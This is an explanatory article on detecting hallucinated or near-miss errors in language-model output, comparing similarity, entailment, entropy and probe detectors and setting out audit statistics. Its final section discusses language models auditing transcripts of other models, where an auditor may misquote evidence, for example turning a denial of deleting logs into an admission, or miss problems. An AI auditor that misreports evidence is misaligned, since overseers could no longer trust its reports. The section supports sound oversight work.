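A text embedding is a vector that a separate model computes for a whole sentence or passage. The model is trained on pairs of related texts to give the texts in each pair similar vectors. The similarity of two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a detector that averages three scores, each meant to be higher for wrong answers. The first is 1 minus the similarity between the answer and the closest source document. The second comes from an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The third is the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents.

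To turn the scores into decisions, Sinha set a threshold by conformal calibration, which guarantees that the detector will catch a chosen share of errors. With 99 answers known to be wrong and a target of 95 percent, it works like this:

1. Compute the score of each wrong answer and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Take the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, because 5 percent of 99 + 1 is 5.
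3. Flag every new answer that scores at least that high.

If a new wrong answer is of the same kind as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95 percent chance of reaching the threshold. This guarantee doesn't cover right answers, and the detector also flags them if they score as high as wrong ones.

| Test set | Errors caught | Right answers wrongly flagged |
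|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth, answers and summaries by six models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval, answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The swapped answers were easy to find. They scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.11 for right answers, and the two groups' scores didn't overlap. On HaluEval, wrong answers averaged 0.33 and right answers 0.30. To catch 95 percent of those errors, the threshold had to fall to 0.06, which flagged every right answer as well. A threshold set to catch 80 percent still flagged 90 percent of the right answers.

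Sinha also gave GPT-4o-mini 200 HaluEval examples and asked whether each answer was faithful to its document. This judge flagged 7 percent of the right answers but caught only 67 percent of the errors. Sinha estimates that the similarity detector would flag about 78 percent of right answers if it caught the same share of errors, so the judge was far better. Even so, if 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the judge would catch about 34 of them and also flag about 67 right ones.

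### How realistic the errors were

Sinha describes the errors in the last three test sets as real, but this is doubtful for HaluEval. According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers because it was instructed to. *UHGEval* (2023) quotes one of the instructions, which told the model to misunderstand the question's context and intention, and asks whether such errors resemble the mistakes models make naturally.

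WikiBio and RAGTruth are more realistic, but Sinha's results for them rest on few error-free examples. About 92 percent of the 238 WikiBio texts contained errors, so about 19 had none. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 faithful answers, so the true rate could plausibly be between 77 and 95 percent.

With a 95 percent target, the result also depends on the errors that are hardest to catch. According to the abstract of Sinha's revised version, entailment models had an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector can therefore rank most errors above most right answers and still be useless when it has to catch nearly all the errors.

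*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of Sinha's work, but Marín compared each answer with the question, while Sinha compared it with the source document. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. On HaluEval, Marín found that plain cosine similarity separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.94, but suspects that the high score comes from traces that ChatGPT's instructions left in its wrong answers.

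To avoid such traces, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, and paired each wrong answer with a correct one of similar length. The correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's in 69 to 78 percent of pairs, depending on the embedding model, compared with 88 to 97 percent on HaluEval. The rate was only 57 percent on technical topics where a wrong answer can keep the structure of the correct one, such as what a database command does.

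Similarity did even worse on TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions. The AUROC was 0.365, so the false answers were usually closer to the question than the true ones. Marín and Sinha disagree about HaluEval but agree that similarity can't reliably detect a wrong answer that shares the right one's topic and vocabulary.

### A sentence with one wrong year

Suppose a source contains the sentence "The river bridge opened to traffic in 1894 after nine years of work, which cost more than six thousand pounds." A model copies it but writes 1884. Nineteen of the sentence's 20 different words are still right.

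In a very simple embedding, each word has a vector of length 1, different words are at right angles, and the sentence's embedding is the average of its words. The similarity between the original and the faulty copy is then

similarity = (19 + s) / 20

where s is the similarity between the vectors for 1894 and 1884. If the two years have nothing in common, the result is 0.95. If s is 0.8, it is 0.99.

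A faithful rewrite might be "Traffic first crossed the river bridge in 1894, when nine years of building had cost over £6,000." It has 17 words and shares 10 of them with the original, so its similarity is 10 / √(20 × 17), or about 0.54. A real embedding model would give the rewrite a higher score because it would treat some of the synonyms as similar, but the faulty copy's score would probably still be higher.

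In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) had a language model write a faithful rewrite and a near copy with one altered fact for each of 8,327 texts. A small embedding model gave the altered copies an average similarity to the original of 0.992, compared with 0.827 for the faithful rewrites, and scored the altered copy higher in 99.6 percent of cases. The rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, which made the comparison harder, but even the quarter of rewrites with the least added length scored lower on average than the altered copies.

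This model doesn't average its tokens, so dilution among the other words can't be the whole explanation. Embedding models learn mainly from which texts belong together, and texts about the bridge belong together even if they give different years. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), even adding "not" to a long sentence about funding left the two versions with a similarity of 0.98.

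Embedding models are particularly weak at distinguishing numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 of them on questions such as who owns over 15 percent of a company, each with two possible answers that differed only in the number. The models ranked the right answer higher 54 percent of the time on average, and did no better than chance with four-digit whole numbers. The test excluded dates, but years may pose the same problem because they usually have four digits too.

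Embedding models often rate numbers as similar because they share characters. Opitz and Michail (2026) found in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* that two widely used models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Such models should likewise rate 1884 as very similar to 1894.

Training can reduce the problem. After Adeola trained the model to prefer faithful rewrites, the share of cases in which it did so rose from 0.4 to 29 percent, though it still usually chose the altered copy. It also became worse at finding texts with the same content in a large collection. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) describes a similar trade-off.

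### Entailment models

An embedding model compresses each text before comparing it with the other. An entailment model processes the source and the claim together, so it can compare 1894 with 1884 directly. It then estimates how likely the source is to support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

In Sinha's tests on HaluEval, a single entailment model flagged every right answer at the 95 percent target, as similarity did. A combination of two models flagged 57 percent of the right answers and caught 93 percent of the errors. Of the methods Sinha tested, only the judge did better, but a 57 percent false alarm rate is still too high for most uses.

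A wrong detail is easy to miss among many supported ones in a long answer, so the program should first split the answer into separate claims, which for the bridge would be the year, the length of the work and the cost. *HalluScan* (2026) points out that the results depend on how well the program splits the answer and finds evidence for each claim.

Entailment is much less useful without a source. When Marín gave an entailment model only the question and the answer, it detected 57.5 percent of the errors written from memory. On TruthfulQA its AUROC was 0.31, even lower than similarity's. The true answers there tend to be longer and more cautiously worded, and the model seems to have given higher scores to the short, confidently worded false ones.

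### Disagreement between repeated answers

Other methods need no source, because they look for signs that the model is unsure. One of them, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers to the same question disagree in meaning. The software asks the question several times, drawing tokens at random, and puts two answers in the same group if an entailment model finds that each follows from the other. It then computes

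semantic entropy = −sum over groups of p × log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in the group. If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is about 1.85. (*OpenHalDet* (2026) describes a version that weights the answers by their probabilities instead of counting them.)

Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning with an entailment model can work well for near misses that come from guessing. A model that doesn't know when a bridge opened might write 1884, 1891 and 1902 on different attempts. All three are plausible, but they contradict one another. The entailment model still has to put them in different groups, which is harder when the year is one detail in a long answer.

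Measuring the entropy of repeated answers can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. In a pilot study in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026), Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers in about 12 percent of the cases where it was wrong. The entropy of those answers is 0, the same as for a fact the model recalls correctly every time.

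If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p on each attempt, ten attempts will all give that answer with probability p^10. That is 0.1 percent for p = 0.5, 35 percent for p = 0.9 and 90 percent for p = 0.99. Further attempts don't help much when p is as high as 0.99, because they only help estimate how often the model gives each answer, not whether the most common one is true.

The sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, also affects the result. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds of the wrong answer, raising them from 9:1 to 81:1, so ten attempts would all give the wrong answer 88 percent of the time. *HACK* (2025) found the same tendency in the Mistral models, which made more high-certainty errors at a temperature of 0.5 than at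 1.

Many of the near misses in earlier sections are probably stable in this way. A model that replaces a rarer fact with a well-known one can do so on every attempt. Comparing different models doesn't always help either, since all six models in Opper's first poll wrongly answered that there is a seahorse emoji.

Li and colleagues tried to make errors less stable by fine-tuning models to word their answers in more varied ways. Their best result was an AUROC of 0.839 for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, up from 0.732. Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.803, so the extra variety accounts for about a third of the gain.

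### Probabilities and hidden states

A simpler method uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. It requires only one answer, but averaging over a sentence can hide a doubtful token. If 19 tokens each have a probability of 0.95 and the year has 0.3, the geometric mean is still about 0.90. Checking the lowest probability among the names and numbers works better. For copied text, a small source margin is a similar warning sign.

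Other detectors are probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. They can use information in the hidden states that doesn't show in the probabilities.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on two kinds of factual error. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston might give her birthplace as Portland. The same model might give Barack Obama's as Chicago, where he lived and worked but wasn't born. Both answers are near misses in category because they are cities, but only the second is based on a real association with the person.

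To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for right answers. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors for Llama 3 8B.

| Detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
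| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Probability detected associated errors no better than chance, and the best probe was only moderately useful. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Their definition of associated errors explains part of this result, because it selects errors in which the model relies on the subject at least as much as it usually does when it is right.

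Associated errors made up 16 percent of all errors in the study, but about 29 percent of errors on the most popular subjects, which are probably the ones people ask about most. Detectors may therefore do worse in everyday use than on a test with many obscure names.

Some newer results look much better. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) groups outputs by length and reports AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 for a detector called the Latent Critic, except on the longest tenth of outputs, where the AUROC was 0.865. These figures combine all kinds of hallucination, so they don't show how well the detector finds near misses.

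How researchers label answers can also make a detector look better than it is. Many studies have counted an answer as right if it shares enough words with a reference answer. The wrong answer "The bridge opened in 1884" shares four of its five words with the correct sentence, so it would easily pass the usual threshold. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, replaced these labels with those of a language model whose judgements were closer to people's. With the new labels, the AUROC of one probability-based detector fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral 7B on one set of questions. Semantic entropy was more stable, but simple rules based on answer length often did about as well.

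Alansari and Luqman (2025) review all these families of detectors in *Large Language Models Hallucination* and recommend combining them. Combining methods helps most when they fail on different errors. Semantic entropy and token probability both fail when the model is confidently wrong, so pairing one of them with a check against a source makes more sense than pairing them with each other.

### Auditing quotations and references

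An audit measures how often a system makes mistakes and what kind they are. It can be much more reliable than a general detector when the right answer is on record, because a program can then check whether the output matches that answer exactly.

For quotations, the program should compare every character after normalisation, which removes differences that don't matter. The audit report has to state the normalisation rules, since they determine what counts as an error. Adeola's steps are a useful starting point: standardise character encoding, straighten curly quotation marks, delete invisible control characters and collapse repeated spaces. But they also remove stray characters outside the basic English set. An audit that removed all such characters would turn "5 µg" into "5 g", which is a million times as much, and wouldn't detect the same mistake by a model.

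If a quotation doesn't match the source, the program can search for the closest passage and mark the differences. The near-verbatim thresholds used to find memorised text should serve only to locate this passage, because a quotation with a wrong year would still meet them. To judge whether the quotation is an altered version of the passage or an invention, the auditor can run the same search on unrelated documents of the same kind and length. If their closest passages are just as similar to the quotation, the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

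The program should check names, numbers, dates, units and negations separately, even in a paraphrase. For the bridge, it would extract 1894, nine years and six thousand pounds from the source and look for each in the answer. It has to treat "£6,000" and "six thousand pounds" as equal, but not 1884 and 1894. A number from the source can still be attached to the wrong thing in the answer, so a person or a language model has to check what each one refers to.

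For references, the program should look up each identifier and compare the record it finds with the reference's other fields, as reference checkers do, because a real DOI may belong to another paper. Court case numbers and web addresses need the same check.

The results should be reported by type of error. Suppose an audit of 200 quotations finds the following:

| Result | Quotations |
|---|---|
| Exact after normalisation | 186 |
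| Different punctuation or capitals | 7 |
| Different words, same meaning | 3 |
| Changed name, number or negation | 2 |
| Exact words, wrong source or speaker | 1 |
| No similar passage in any source | 1 |

An exact-match score would be 93 percent, or slightly more if it counts the quotation from the wrong source as a match. Similarity scoring might accept 199 of the 200 quotations. Neither figure shows that four quotations, or 2 percent, could seriously mislead a reader.

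### How many quotations to check

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that 200 randomly chosen quotations are all correct is (1 − p)^200. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

The error rate could therefore still be as high as about 1.5 percent, or 150 faulty quotations in 10,000. For any sample without errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of quotations in the sample.

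| Quotations checked, no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the sample of 200 contains one error, the bound rises to about 2.4 percent, and with two it is about 3.1 percent.

The bound applies only to the kind of quotation in the sample. If just 40 of the 200 quotations contain a number and none of those numbers is wrong, the upper bound on the rate of wrong numbers in such quotations is 7.2 percent. An auditor who is mainly worried about numbers should therefore sample more of those quotations and report them separately.

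The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster within a document, as in the computing-education paper with seven hallucinated references. In the worst case, a document's quotations are either all right or all wrong. If the 200 quotations came from 20 documents, the audit would have only 20 independent observations, and the bound would be 13.9 percent. Taking one or two quotations from each of many documents is safer.

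Finally, the upper bound on the error rate depends on how many errors the judge catches. If a judge catches only 67 percent of errors, as GPT-4o-mini did, and finds none in 200 quotations, the bound rises from 1.5 to about 2.2 percent. The bound could be higher for near misses, because a judge probably catches fewer of them than of obvious errors.

### When the auditor is a language model

Researchers also use language models to audit other models. The auditor reads transcripts of conversations, reports problems and quotes passages as evidence, but it can make copying errors in those quotations too. Suppose a model wrote "I did not delete the logs" and the auditor quotes it as "I did delete the logs". The misquotation looks like strong evidence of misconduct, and a similarity check would probably accept it.

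Claude Haiku 4.5 misquoted the medical guidelines far more often than Claude Opus 5 did, so a cheap model used to audit thousands of transcripts may produce many altered quotations.

An ordinary program can check an auditor's quotations. The auditor gives the message number, the speaker and the quoted words, and the program looks for those words in that message. If the auditor shortens a quotation with an ellipsis, the program should show the missing words to the reviewer. Otherwise "I would never delete the logs" could become "I would … delete the logs", which reverses the meaning even though every remaining word is genuine.

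Quoting by reference would prevent altered wording here too. But if the auditor has already written its own version, the program shouldn't just replace it with the original the way the editing tool for coding agents does, because the auditor may have based its finding on the altered words. When a quotation fails the check, someone has to recheck whether the original supports the finding.

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) changed a fact in each of 1,001 answers from a science forum, for example by replacing DNA with RNA. They asked nine models whether an answer contained an error and where it was. GPT-4o judged 67 percent of the answers correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. When it saw the original and altered answers side by side, it identified the altered one only 60 percent of the time.

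When the models had to mark a replaced term, they often marked something else. Of 5,826 wrong marks, 61 percent were unrelated to the actual error, and many were technical terms or names that merely stood out. The marked text does appear in the answer, so a check that only matches the wording would accept it. Current auditors probably do better, since these models are now old and had no source to consult, but a person should still read a sample of the findings along with the text around each quotation.

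Checking quotations also can't reveal problems the auditor missed, because the auditor doesn't quote anything from transcripts it labels harmless. To estimate how many problems it misses, people have to read a random sample of those transcripts. If they read 200 and find no problems, up to about 1.5 percent of the transcripts labeled harmless could still contain one.
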